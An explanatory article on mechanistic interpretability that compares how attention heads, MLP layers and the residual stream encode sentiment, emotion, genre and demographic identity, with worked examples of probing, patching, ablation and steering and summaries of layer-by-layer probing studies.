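# Where transformers encode sentiment, style and topic: attention heads, MLP layers and the residual stream compared

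## What it means for a component to encode a property of a text

A transformer language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. As it processes a passage, it computes many numbers called activations. Researchers can often tell from these whether the passage is positive or negative, whether its style is formal or casual, and what it is about. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, try to find which parts of the network hold this information and at what depth. The parts compared here are the attention heads, the MLP layers and the residual stream.

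Sentiment, emotion, style, genre and topic are text attributes, which belong to a passage as a whole, whereas being a noun belongs to a word. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, built a set of texts in which several such attributes vary separately. They took 221 small events and had the model GPT-4o write up each one with a good and a bad outcome, in eight versions, four that vary the tone and four that vary the audience. In one event, a restaurant changes the time of a reservation. The casual complaint begins "We got a confusing message about the time change on Monday". The complaint for children ends "they didn't tell everyone well, so people had to wait longer", and in the formal one, patrons suffer unnecessary delays. All three have the same topic and sentiment, but their style differs throughout the sentence.

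Many experiments use simpler texts. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) filled a film review template with either two positive words or two negative ones. One such review was "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They then looked at which word the model predicted next.

### The transformer block

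The model first looks up a vector for each token, its embedding. From then on every position in the text has one running vector, the residual stream, with a few hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. These vectors pass through a stack of blocks, or layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that turns up in much of the early work, has 12 of them, so layer 6 of 12 is halfway up. Each block makes two additions. If x is the vector at one position as it enters the block, then

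x′ = x + Σₕ headₕ

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next block. After the last block, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher the score, the likelier the token.

These equations come from *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), with simplified notation. They leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that modern models apply before each component. For any fixed input, this step is approximately a linear map combined with a single scaling factor. The neighbouring weights can absorb the linear map, and the factor only changes how much each component contributes.

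An attention head at position i computes a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it in a form equivalent to

headₕ(i) = Σⱼ≤ᵢ aᵢⱼ Wₕ xⱼ

The weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1 and determine how much position i receives from position j. The head computes them by comparing the vectors at the two positions. The matrix Wₕ determines which part of xⱼ the head reads and in what form it adds that part to the stream at i. A layer has many heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights.

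An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron; some papers write FFN, for feed-forward network) computes

MLP(x′) = W₂ g(W₁ x′)

where g is a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. The entries of g(W₁ x′) are the layer's neurons. There is no j in this formula. The same computation runs separately at every position.

### Moving and transforming information

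In these equations, only the sum inside the attention head contains vectors from other positions. It follows from the architecture alone that information about a text attribute can move from one position to another only through attention.

An attribute spread over a passage can reach the last token only through attention heads, because an MLP layer can only transform information already at its own position. For example, the film template could be filled in once with "incredible" and "enjoyed" and once with "horrible" and "hated", giving two prompts with the same number of tokens. Both end in "is", so the embedding at the last position is identical. If the heads there took nothing from earlier positions, each block would add the same vector in both cases, and the model would give the positive and negative reviews the same continuation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage,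 Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the Anthropic paper that introduced the residual-stream view of transformers, describes the limiting case of a model with no layers, which has only the present token to use and can at best reproduce how often one token follows another.

A head that moves sentiment to a later position may not have computed it, because an MLP layer at the earlier position can do that first. In negated sentences such as "You never fail", Tigges and colleagues found that the sentiment measured at "fail" starts out negative in the first layers of GPT-2 small and turns positive in later layers. With one of their methods, this happened in 96% of 27 such examples. Some head has to bring information about "never" to the position of "fail", but they suspect that MLP layers play a large part in the reversal. They also found that sentiment accumulates at commas and at the word "movie", which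 have no sentiment of their own, before heads move it to the end of the prompt. Sentiment can therefore pass through several positions before it reaches the last token, with an MLP layer processing it at each one.

Attention heads also transform the information they move, through the matrix Wₕ, and a head that attends mostly to its own position moves almost nothing between positions. The equations establish only how information moves between positions. The claim that MLP layers do most of the transforming and also retrieve stored facts is a generalisation from experiments, and Barez and colleagues say only that they "often" do.

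The residual stream has a different standing from both. Adding up the updates over all the blocks gives, at each position,

x_final = x₀ + (all head outputs) + (all MLP outputs)

where x₀ is the embedding. The stream is a running total, and in the words of Elhage and colleagues "it doesn't do any processing itself". To ask whether sentiment comes from the heads or from the residual stream is a bit like asking whether someone's savings come from the deposits or from the balance.

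The comparison between the residual stream and the components that add to it is also uneven. After the last block, the prediction depends only on the stream at the final position, so replacing that vector with the one from another text also replaces the prediction, whichever components contributed to it. However, because the stream is a sum, it can hide an attribute that is visible in a single component's output if another component writes the opposite amount. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream until a later component removes it, and they saw hints of neurons and heads that do this by writing the negative of what they read. An attribute may therefore be clear in one head's output but faint in the stream a few layers later.

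### Readable, written and used

"Which component encodes sentiment?" can mean three things: where an observer can read sentiment off the activations, which component added it to the residual stream, or which activations the model's output depends on. These can be different places. For example, an MLP layer might produce sentiment information at an earlier comma, and a head in layer 5 might copy it to the last token. Sentiment would then be readable at the last token from layer 5 upwards, but the output might depend on the activations at the comma and hardly at all on the stream at some layer where a classifier does well.

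In philosophy, Harding (2023) makes a similar division in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposing three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform some task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activation to get the property wrong, as when a model takes a sarcastic review for praise. Her tests for all three start from a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. The first two criteria correspond to the readable and used senses. None of the three covers which component wrote the property, because she treats everything below the activation as one upstream system, whereas comparing heads with MLP layers requires examining that system's parts separately.

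*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to two parts of her account. It rejects the criterion about error, arguing that misrepresentation by itself explains nothing, and it argues that tying the criteria to a task makes claims about representation less general. The second objection matters in practice, because a vector may decide the answer when the prompt asks for a label, "positive" or "negative", and play no part when the model continues the review. But an experiment can only measure use on a particular task, so a result about use needs its task stated, and further experiments are needed to show how far it carries over to others. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, also require more than correlation. They draw on criteria under which an internal feature represents a thing only if it has a causal role in the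 model's behaviour towards that thing. By this standard, being able to read an attribute from a component is not enough to show that the component encodes it, though many papers use "encode" in that weaker sense.

### The methods in two dimensions

To illustrate all the standard methods with a small example, suppose the residual stream has just two numbers per position, and that at the last token the activations average (3, 1) for positive texts and (1, 1) for negative texts.

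**Difference in means.** Subtracting one average from the other gives

v = μ₊ − μ₋ = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)

This is a direction, a vector in activation space along which the attribute varies. Scaled to length 1, it is u = (1, 0). The dot product u·x measures how far an activation x lies along this direction, which here is the first coordinate of x. The midpoint between the averages is 2. A new text with the activation (2.6, 0.4) scores 2.6, which is above the midpoint, so it counts as positive.

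In real models, a direction that encodes a property such as sentiment generally spans many coordinates of the residual stream, because the model would behave the same if the stream's axes were rotated along with every matrix that acts on it. In an MLP layer, the function g acts on each neuron separately, so a single neuron is more likely to be meaningful on its own than a single coordinate is.

**Probe.** A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict the attribute from activations with known labels. The usual kind is a logistic regression:

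p(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

With w = (2, 0) and b = −4, the probe gives the activation (2.6, 0.4) a probability of 0.77. The weights w also define a direction, which is often close to the difference in means. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction) between the difference in means and the weights of a logistic probe for sentiment. A probe shows whether an attribute can be read from the activations, provided that it has not learned to detect something merely correlated with the attribute.

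Because the stream is a sum, the difference (2, 0) is the sum of the differences in each component's average output. Suppose that every text ends in the same token, so that the embedding contributes nothing to the difference. One head's output differs by (1.4, 0.3) between positive and negative texts, the other heads together by (0.2, −0.1), and the MLP layers by (0.4, −0.2). The single head then wrote 1.4 of the 2 units, or 70%. Ferrando and colleagues describe the same calculation for the model's output, where multiplying a component's output by a token's column of the final matrix gives that component's direct contribution to the token's score. Both calculations count only direct contributions, so the MLP layers get credit for their 0.4 units even though they could not have written them without the heads' output.

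**Activation patching.** Here the experimenter runs the model on a text s, replaces the activation of a component c with the one from another text t, and measures how the output changes:

effect = f(s) − f(s, with c(s) replaced by c(t))

For sentiment, f is often the score of "great" minus the score of "terrible". Say that t is a negative text whose activation is y = (1.2, 1.5). Patching the whole vector puts (1.2, 1.5) in place of (2.6, 0.4). A finer version exchanges only the part along the direction,

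x̃ = x − (u·x)u + (u·y)u

and gives (1.2, 0.4), which is on the negative side and keeps the rest of the original activation.

**Ablation.** Ablation removes a component's output by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts. It too has a version for a single direction,

x̃ = x − (u·x)u + mu

where m is the average position along u, in this case 2. The result is (2, 0.4), exactly on the boundary. Using zero for m would give (0, 0.4), which lies further to the negative side than the average negative text. It would make the review look like a savage one when the aim was to take its sentiment away. Ferrando and colleagues warn more generally that zeros can push a model away from the activations it normally produces, and that this can undermine the conclusions.

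**Steering.** To steer a model is to add a multiple of the direction to its activations while it generates text:

x̃ = x + αv

With α = −1, this subtracts (2, 0) and leaves (0.6, 0.4), which counts as negative. Tigges and colleagues did this to a prompt that began with an enthusiastic film review, and the continuations grew more negative as they subtracted more of the sentiment direction.

| Operation | Activation afterwards | Probe's probability of "positive" |
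|---|---|---|
| None | (2.6, 0.4) | 0.77 |
| Patching along the direction, from (1.2, 1.5) | (1.2, 0.4) | 0.17 |
| Ablation along the direction, to the average | (2, 0.4) | 0.50 |
| Ablation along the direction, to zero | (0, 0.4) | 0.02 |
| Steering with α = −1 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.06 |

The last column gives the probe's reading, which the model's output need not follow. If the later layers made their prediction from the second coordinate alone, the probe would be just as accurate, but none of the operations in the table would change the model's output. Determining whether the model uses the direction requires intervening on it and checking the output. Even then, a null result is hard to interpret because other components may hold a copy of the same information.

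### How much one direction holds

The example is too simple in one respect. Suppose the good and bad versions of one event differ by (2, 3), and those of another by (2, −3). The average difference is still (2, 0), but only 4/13 (about 31%) of the squared length of each pair's difference lies along the first axis.

Du and colleagues found something very like this in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. For each event and version, they subtracted the activation of the negative text from that of the positive one, then added up all these differences and scaled the sum to length 1. The resulting direction was stable: average differences for events they had held back had a median cosine similarity with it of 0.953 to 0.975, depending on the model and on how they condensed each text into one vector. Yet it accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical single difference. Some of the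 rest presumably comes from the wording of the particular event, but not all of it, because they could still use what remained to tell a text's tone or audience better than chance. A sentiment direction is thus a real regularity across many texts, but removing it from an activation leaves most of the difference between a particular positive text and its negative counterpart.

### Where reading and use come apart

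In real models too, a probe can accurately read a property from directions that have little effect on the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for true and false statements at layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using prompts that told the model to answer wrongly. They broke the activations down into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few directions at a time. They then ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in it. The top 100 of the two rankings shared 12 features. Chance would give fewer than one, but the other 88 features in the probe's top 100 ranked lower for their effect on the answer. Removing features on both lists changed the answer for 13% to 27% of statements,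 depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features found only on the probe's list changed it for 6%, and removing random features changed it for 1%. Truth is not a text attribute in the sense used here, so these figures are not estimates for sentiment or style, but they show that a probe's weights can be a poor guide to what drives the output.

A component can also affect a model's output when probes recover little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies object counting in vision transformers, which process image patches as tokens. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, a probe recovered the count from the object tokens with high accuracy, but patching them no longer affected the answer. A weak probe result at some layer is therefore a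 poor reason to leave that layer out of an intervention experiment.

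## Probing by layer: at what depth attributes can be read

A layer-by-layer probing study measures how well a classifier can read an attribute from each layer of a model. Researchers run texts with known labels, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, through the model without changing its weights. They save the residual stream after every block. At each layer, they combine each text's vectors into one, then train a separate classifier on some of the texts and test it on the rest. Plotting test accuracy against depth shows where the attribute is easiest to read.

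A text of 50 tokens has 50 vectors at each layer. Researchers reduce these to one vector by pooling, which they do in different ways. Suppose a text of three tokens has the activations (1, 0), (3, −2) and (2, 5). Last-token pooling keeps only (2, 5). Mean pooling gives the average, (2, 1). Max pooling takes the largest value in each coordinate, (3, 5), and min pooling the smallest, (1, −2). A probe on the last token can use only what attention heads have brought there, whereas the other methods also pick up information still at earlier positions.

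The highest probe score among about 30 layers is partly luck. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) avoided this problem in *From Encoding to Generation* by choosing the best layer on the training texts and using the test texts only once. Their accuracy was 65.6% when choosing the layer and 63.6% on the test texts.

### Sentiment and emotion in Llama models

Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, probed three instruction-tuned models from Meta: Llama 3.2 1B with 16 layers, Llama 3.2 3B with 28, and Llama 3.1 8B with 32. Three of their datasets (SST-2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes) consist of film reviews labelled positive or negative. A fourth, Emotion, sorts short texts into joy, sadness, anger, fear, love and surprise. They tried twelve classifiers, including logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks, and six pooling methods: the four above,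 a concatenation of mean, max and min, and an average weighted towards tokens with larger activations. They probed the residual stream because it had done marginally better in preliminary tests.

With the last token, binary sentiment was easiest to read near the middle of all three models: at block 9 of 16, block 14 of 28, and blocks 12 to 15 of 32. (The paper numbers layers from zero, so its layer 0 is block 1 here.) The best accuracies were between 88% and 95%. The results for the largest model also show how much depends on pooling:

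| Dataset | Last token | Best result | Second-best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.33%, block 15 | 96.05%, block 4 | 95.99%, block 15 |
| IMDB | 92.73%, block 12 | 95.79%, block 5 | 95.76%, block 17 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 91.83%, block 15 | 92.03%, block 10 | 92.03%, block 15 |
| Emotion | 68.85%, block 5 | 86.85%, block 1 | 86.55%, block 1 |

Di Palma and colleagues conclude that sentiment is most detectable in the middle layers and emotion in the early ones. The last-token results support this for sentiment, but in the pooled results sentiment is about as readable an eighth of the way up the model as in the middle. On SST-2, the accuracies at blocks 4 and 15 of the 8B model differ by one review out of 1,821. The table also gives the best of up to 2,304 combinations of layer, classifier and pooling method, so small differences mean little.

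The last token was never the best choice. It lost the most on Emotion, 10 to 18 percentage points depending on the model. Among the film review datasets, it lost the most on IMDB, which has the longest reviews. The loss there was 3 to 4 points in each model. This fits the finding by Tigges and colleagues that sentiment accumulates at commas and nouns throughout the text, since an average over all tokens would include those positions.

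The probes also did better than prompting the models. The abstract reports a gain of up to 14% for binary sentiment, but the gain varies widely with model size. On IMDB, the 1B model scored 69% with its best prompt and 94% with a probe, while the 8B model scored 94.6% and 95.8%. On Emotion, even the 8B model scored only 56% with its best prompt, compared with 87% with a probe. This comparison favours the probes, which were trained on at least 6,000 labelled examples from the same dataset, while the prompts contained a handful or none. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3 models. Their emotion probe beat prompting by 21 points in the 0.6B model and by 2 points in the 8B model.

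### Why emotion can peak in the first block

It may seem odd that a model's first block would be the best place to read emotion. Before that block, a mean-pooled vector is just the average of the embeddings e(t) of the text's T tokens, and a linear probe computes

w·x̄ + b = (1/T) Σₜ w·e(t) + b

Each word has a fixed score, w·e(t), and the text's score is the average. Such a probe ignores word order, so it would give "happy, not sad" and "sad, not happy" the same score. One block later, attention has mixed in some context, but the words are still easy to recover. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe can identify the token at a position most easily in the earliest layers. If many of the texts contain words like "furious" or "scared", an early peak is unsurprising.

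*Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this reading. Some components of emotion also occasionally peaked in very early layers in that study, but probes trained there did poorly on later layers.

The early peak also disappears under other conditions. Zhang and Zhong probed the last token at five depths on about 400,000 Reddit-style texts with seven labels. In Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy rose from 14% (chance) at the embedding to 74% at layer 7 and 78% at layer 14 of 28, and was 77% at the end. In Qwen3-4B, it peaked at 80% at layer 27 of 36. Bollepally and colleagues used mean pooling on Llama 3.2 3B and found a peak at layer 11 of 28, with similar scores from layer 8 to 17. In the same model, Di Palma and colleagues got their best emotion result at block 2. These two studies differ in their labels and in the details of pooling, but the wording of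 the texts seems the most likely explanation for the different peaks. Bollepally and colleagues used texts that describe situations, such as "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball" (labeled angry), so a reader has to infer the emotion from the event.

Keeman (*Whether, Not Which*, 2026) tested this more directly by writing 96 short emotional scenes without emotion words. One describes a table set for two, with an untouched plate, a photo and a small urn. He probed Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). Probes told emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly within the first 9% to 38% of the layers. Telling eight emotions apart was harder. AUROC was at least 0.999 on texts with emotion words, but on the scenes it was 0.93 to 0.95 in the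 1B models and 0.98 to 0.99 in the larger ones.

So early layers encode more than the presence of emotion words, at least for the question of whether a scene is emotional at all. When Keeman gave the probe 24 neutral stories that were as detailed as the emotional ones, it assigned them an average emotion probability of 4%, which suggests that it was not simply detecting vividness. His peak layers for texts with emotion words are much less informative because nearly every score was 1.000. The peak fell at layer 18 of 32 in the base Llama-3-8B and at layer 32 in the instruction-tuned version.

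### Valence and other properties of single words

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed for properties of words instead of texts. They used 58 measures from psychology. Some are human ratings, such as valence (how positive or negative a word is), concreteness and the age at which people say they learned the word. Others are word frequencies or the speed with which people recognise a word. Five of the ten models were decoders, like those described so far, and had 14 to 32 billion parameters. The other five were smaller encoders, such as BERT, in which each position can take in information from both directions. They extracted a vector for each word in three ways: from the word alone, from the sentence "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and as an average over 50 sentences containing the word. At each layer, they used linear regression to predict each measure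 from these vectors and calculated R², the share of the measure's variation that the regression explains.

Measures of how common a word is peaked early, and valence, concreteness and social meaning peaked later. The order was similar across models, but the exact depths varied. After a correction for chance, described below, no measure peaked in the final layer of any model. In the decoders, fewer than 1% of the peaks fell in the last fifth of the layers. Tikhomirova and Wulff note that, despite the decline towards the end, the information may still be present but harder for a linear probe to read.

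The method of obtaining the vectors made about as much difference as the choice of model. Words in context gave flat profiles that stayed at 80% to 90% of the maximum through much of the network, while isolated words gave sharper and later peaks.

In 2019, Tenney et al. and Jawahar et al. described BERT as a kind of pipeline, with surface features in the lower layers, then syntax, then meaning. Later work on decoders found that meaning was easiest to read in the middle layers. Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest that each account is right for its own type of model. In their data, the pipeline's rough order holds, but its stages are not separate.

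### Genre

In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) tested whether the genre of a roughly paragraph-sized chunk of text can be read from Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers. The model's instruction-tuned version wrote texts from 669 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo split these into 3,914 chunks and labelled them, mainly as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code, and people checked the labels. A second dataset, CORE, contains web texts in eight categories, such as news reports, opinion and personal blogs.

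They averaged the activations over each chunk and trained a range of simple classifiers. They scored these by macro F1, which combines precision and recall, gives every category equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The best score was 0.98 on the generated texts and 0.71 on CORE, and scores rose with depth on both. The 0.98 is probably inflated, because code and stories look very different and the texts came from the model under study. CORE is closer to the ordinary problem of telling a news report from an opinion piece, and the probes made many mistakes on it.

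### The profiles compared

| Study | Property | Model | Vector | Best depth | Baseline or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di Palma and colleagues | sentiment | Llama 3.1 8B | last token | 12–15 of 32 | none reported |
| Di Palma and colleagues | sentiment | Llama 3.1 8B | pooled | 4–17 of 32 | none reported |
| Di Palma and colleagues | emotion | Llama 3.1 8B | pooled | 1 of 32 | none reported |
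| Zhang and Zhong | emotion | Llama 3.2 3B | last token | 14 of 28 | embedding layer |
| Bollepally and colleagues | emotion | Llama 3.2 3B | mean | 11 of 28 | word counts |
| Tikhomirova and Wulff | word measures | ten models | word | varies, never last | shuffled values |
| Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues | genre | Mistral-7B | mean | rises with depth | random weights |

When the probe reads the last token, or when single words don't make the emotion obvious, sentiment and emotion are both generally easiest to read around the middle layers or somewhat later. Genre looks different, since its scores kept rising with depth. It is hard to tell from one model whether this is true of genre in general, particularly since none of these studies probed sentiment and genre on the same texts.

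The best depth for reading sentiment also varies between models. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) derived a positive–negative direction from short stories about nine emotions and tested it on SST-2. In standard models, the direction worked best at about 50% to 67% of the depth. In models trained on the written-out reasoning of a larger model, it worked best at 86% or deeper and much worse in the middle. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, it worked best at the last block, block 28.

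### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe that labels nouns and verbs correctly may be reading grammar from the activations. But it may also use the activations only to recognise each word, and have memorised during its own training that "film" is usually a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, so that "film" might always be tag 7. Because the tags are arbitrary, a probe can predict them only by memorising them. They then defined

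selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their results for part-of-speech tagging on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, were as follows:

| Layer and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Layer 1, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Layer 2, linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

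The two probes on layer 1 are almost equally accurate, but the one with a hidden layer is far better at memorising. Probes are more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, but less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read in layer 1, which gives a probe an advantage there that has little to do with grammar. This could also explain the early peaks for emotion.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this method's assumption that the activations contain nothing that would help with the control task. The activations contain word identity, which is all the task requires, so a high control score may reflect the activations as much as the probe. In that paper's experiments, a prompt-based probe ranked worst by selectivity among those compared, although another test had suggested the opposite.

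Control tasks of this kind are hard to apply to whole texts. Unlike a word, a review usually occurs only once, so no probe can predict the random label of a review it has not seen. With two equally common labels, control accuracy stays at about 50%. A layer with 95% accuracy then has a selectivity of 45 and one with 90% has 40, so selectivity ranks the layers the same way accuracy does. Shuffling the labels can reveal procedural mistakes, such as test texts leaking into the training set, but it does not lower the score of a probe that relies on single words.

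Tikhomirova and Wulff ran a control of this second type, shuffling the values of each measure among the words. Since the test words were new to the probe, R² on shuffled values was always negative, between −0.58 and −0.01. Selectivity is the real R² minus the shuffled one, so a real R² of 0.60 and a shuffled one of −0.10 would give 0.70. The subtraction therefore raises the score, most at layers where the probe overfits the shuffled values worst, although Hewitt and Liang intended it to penalise memorising. In the encoders, using selectivity instead of plain R² also reduced the share of peaks in the last fifth of the layers from 30% to 7%.

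Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues used a different control, a copy of Mistral-7B with random weights, and their probes did better on the real model. The probes could still rely on spurious correlations, although the researchers take such a result to mean that they do not. A model with random weights still gives each word its own vector, but training, among other things, gives related words similar vectors. This alone would help a probe recognise a sports report from names of sports that were not in its training data.

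### Words that give the label away

A more useful baseline for text attributes is a classifier that sees only which words occur in the text, usually weighted by how distinctive they are (TF-IDF). For sentiment, activations clearly improve on this baseline. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.83 using words and word pairs and 0.97 using activations, and attributes the difference to phrases like "not bad", sarcasm and the scope of negation. For toxic language and attempts to bypass a model's safety training, words alone reached 0.90 to 0.98.

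In the worst case, the activations add nothing to what a classifier can learn from the words alone. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) tested whether probes could read how well supported a medical claim is. Probes could do this in 22 models, but a word-based classifier did better, and adding the activations to it did not improve the result for any model.

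Bollepally and colleagues probed for ten emotions, so chance was 10%, and a control with shuffled labels would give their probe a selectivity of about 54 points. Barez and colleagues describe high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, but a word-based classifier reached 54.6% on the same texts, which accounts for about 45 of the 54 points. The remaining 9 are a better estimate of what the model adds by processing the words in context. Di Palma and colleagues report no such baseline, so nobody can make the same calculation for their 87% on emotion.

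### Information that the model does not use

A peak in the profile does not show which block computed the attribute, because information stays in the residual stream until a later component removes it. It also does not show that the model uses the attribute. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that required a property, such as a verb's tense or whether its subject is singular or plural, with models trained on tasks for which it was irrelevant. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. This held even when the models learned their word embeddings from scratch, so the information was not simply left over from earlier training on other text.

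## Probing by component: heads, MLP outputs and the residual stream compared

Most of the layer profiles so far come from the residual stream, which *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes as the typical place to train a probe. Researchers can also train one on the output of a single attention head or MLP layer, before the model adds it to the stream. If the probe on a head does better than the one on the stream, that does not necessarily mean the model encodes the attribute in that head, because a fair comparison is hard to set up.

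One problem in comparing these probes is that their inputs differ in size. In Mistral-7B, the residual stream and the output of an MLP layer both have 4,096 dimensions, while a head produces only 128 numbers, which a matrix then maps into the stream. A linear probe on the stream therefore has 32 times as many weights to fit as a probe on a head. With only a few hundred labelled texts, the stream probe can fit chance patterns in the training set and do worse on new texts.

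There are also far more heads to choose from. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads (32 in each of its 32 blocks), but only 33 points at which to read the stream: the embedding and the output of each block. Suppose no activation carries information about an attribute with two equally common labels, and each probe is tested on 200 texts. Accuracy then varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The best of 33 independent probes would score about 57% on average, and the best of 1,024 about 61%. The real gap is probably smaller because heads resemble each other. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a few other heads are often enough to reconstruct the vectors from which a head computes its output.

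The residual stream has its own advantage because it accumulates component outputs. After block 20, a probe on the stream can draw on the outputs of 640 heads and 20 MLP layers, while a probe on one head in that block can use only that head's output.

### Dilution

Accumulation can also make an attribute harder to read. Suppose that one head adds +1 along some direction for positive texts and −1 for negative ones, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Classifying texts by the sign of this number gives the right answer with probability

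Φ(1 / 0.5) = Φ(2) ≈ 97.7%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now nine other components write along the same direction for reasons unrelated to sentiment, and each adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Variances add up, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 9) ≈ 3.04, and the sign is right with probability

Φ(1 / 3.04) ≈ 63%

The head's contribution is still there in full, but along this direction the noise mostly hides it.

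A probe on the full stream can do better if other dimensions carry information about the noise. If a second coordinate contains exactly the sum of the nine noise terms, subtracting it from the first leaves the head's original output, and accuracy returns to 97.7%. If the second coordinate also has noise of its own, with a standard deviation of 1, the best linear probe subtracts 0.9 times that coordinate and gets 82% right. A trained probe can find such corrections if it has enough labelled texts, but a method that gives every dimension a fixed weight cannot, so dilution affects it more.

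### Demographic groups in Mistral-7B

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, compared 1,089 locations in Mistral-7B: the 1,024 heads, the outputs of the 32 MLP layers and the 33 points in the residual stream. The property probed was a survey respondent's demographic group. Each of the 169 groups combined two attributes, which the prompt stated directly, for example that the respondent is aged 30–49 and a Democrat. Robbani wrote four versions of each prompt and averaged the activations at the last token.

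A demographic identity named in a prompt is similar to a text attribute but not the same. The model only has to carry two short phrases to the end of the prompt, whereas a review's sentiment may depend on words throughout the text.

Robbani tested whether groups with similar opinions also have similar activations at a given location in the model. Decoding the group from the activations would be a weak test, since the prompt names the group. For each pair of groups, Robbani computed the average Wasserstein distance between their answers to up to 300 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. This is how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one group's distribution into the other's. The distance between two groups in the model is one minus the cosine similarity of their activations. A location's fidelity is the Spearman (rank) correlation between the survey distances and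 the model's distances.

Suppose the survey distances are 0.10 between groups A and B, 0.25 between B and C, and 0.30 between A and C. A head with distances of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09 for the same pairs puts them in the same order as the survey, so its fidelity is 1. A location with distances of 0.05, 0.09 and 0.04 has a fidelity of −0.5.

Robbani calculated fidelity separately for six types of group:

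| Groups defined by | Best head | Best point in stream | Head, held out | Stream, held out | Random projection, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
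| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The best attention head scored higher than the best point in the residual stream for every type. The MLP outputs had about the same fidelity as the residual stream.

The scores in the first two columns are partly due to chance, because each location was chosen for its high score. To measure this effect, Robbani shuffled the groups in the survey data 2,000 times and found the best head each time. Its score averaged 0.21 to 0.32, depending on the type. In all six types, the best head on the real data scored above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. For the held-out columns, Robbani chose each location using three versions of the prompt and scored it on the fourth. The heads' scores fell considerably, but they kept their lead over the residual stream in five types. For education and income, the lead almost disappeared.

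The 1,024 random projections control for the size and number of the heads. Each one turns the 4,096 numbers in the stream into 128 random weighted sums, so it has as many dimensions as a head. The projections scored about the same as the stream itself, so neither the heads' smaller size nor their greater number explains their lead.

Dilution could explain the heads' lead, as Robbani suggests, because a random projection of the stream contains the same mixture of signal and noise. Cosine similarity also weights every dimension equally, so it cannot make the corrections a trained probe can. The heads' lead might therefore be smaller with trained probes, which did slightly better on the stream in preliminary tests by Di Palma and colleagues.

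The result for MLP layers is less certain. Their outputs have 4,096 dimensions, like the stream, and Robbani did not include them in the held-out comparison or make random projections of them. Dilution from summing the outputs cannot directly explain their low fidelity, because Robbani read them before they were summed. But an MLP layer takes the diluted stream as its input, so it may pass on some of the noise.

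Only particular heads beat the residual stream. Robbani also averaged fidelity over all the heads in each quarter of the model. For religion and party, the highest of these averages was 0.23, slightly below the 0.26 at the best point in the stream. The other five types show the same pattern.

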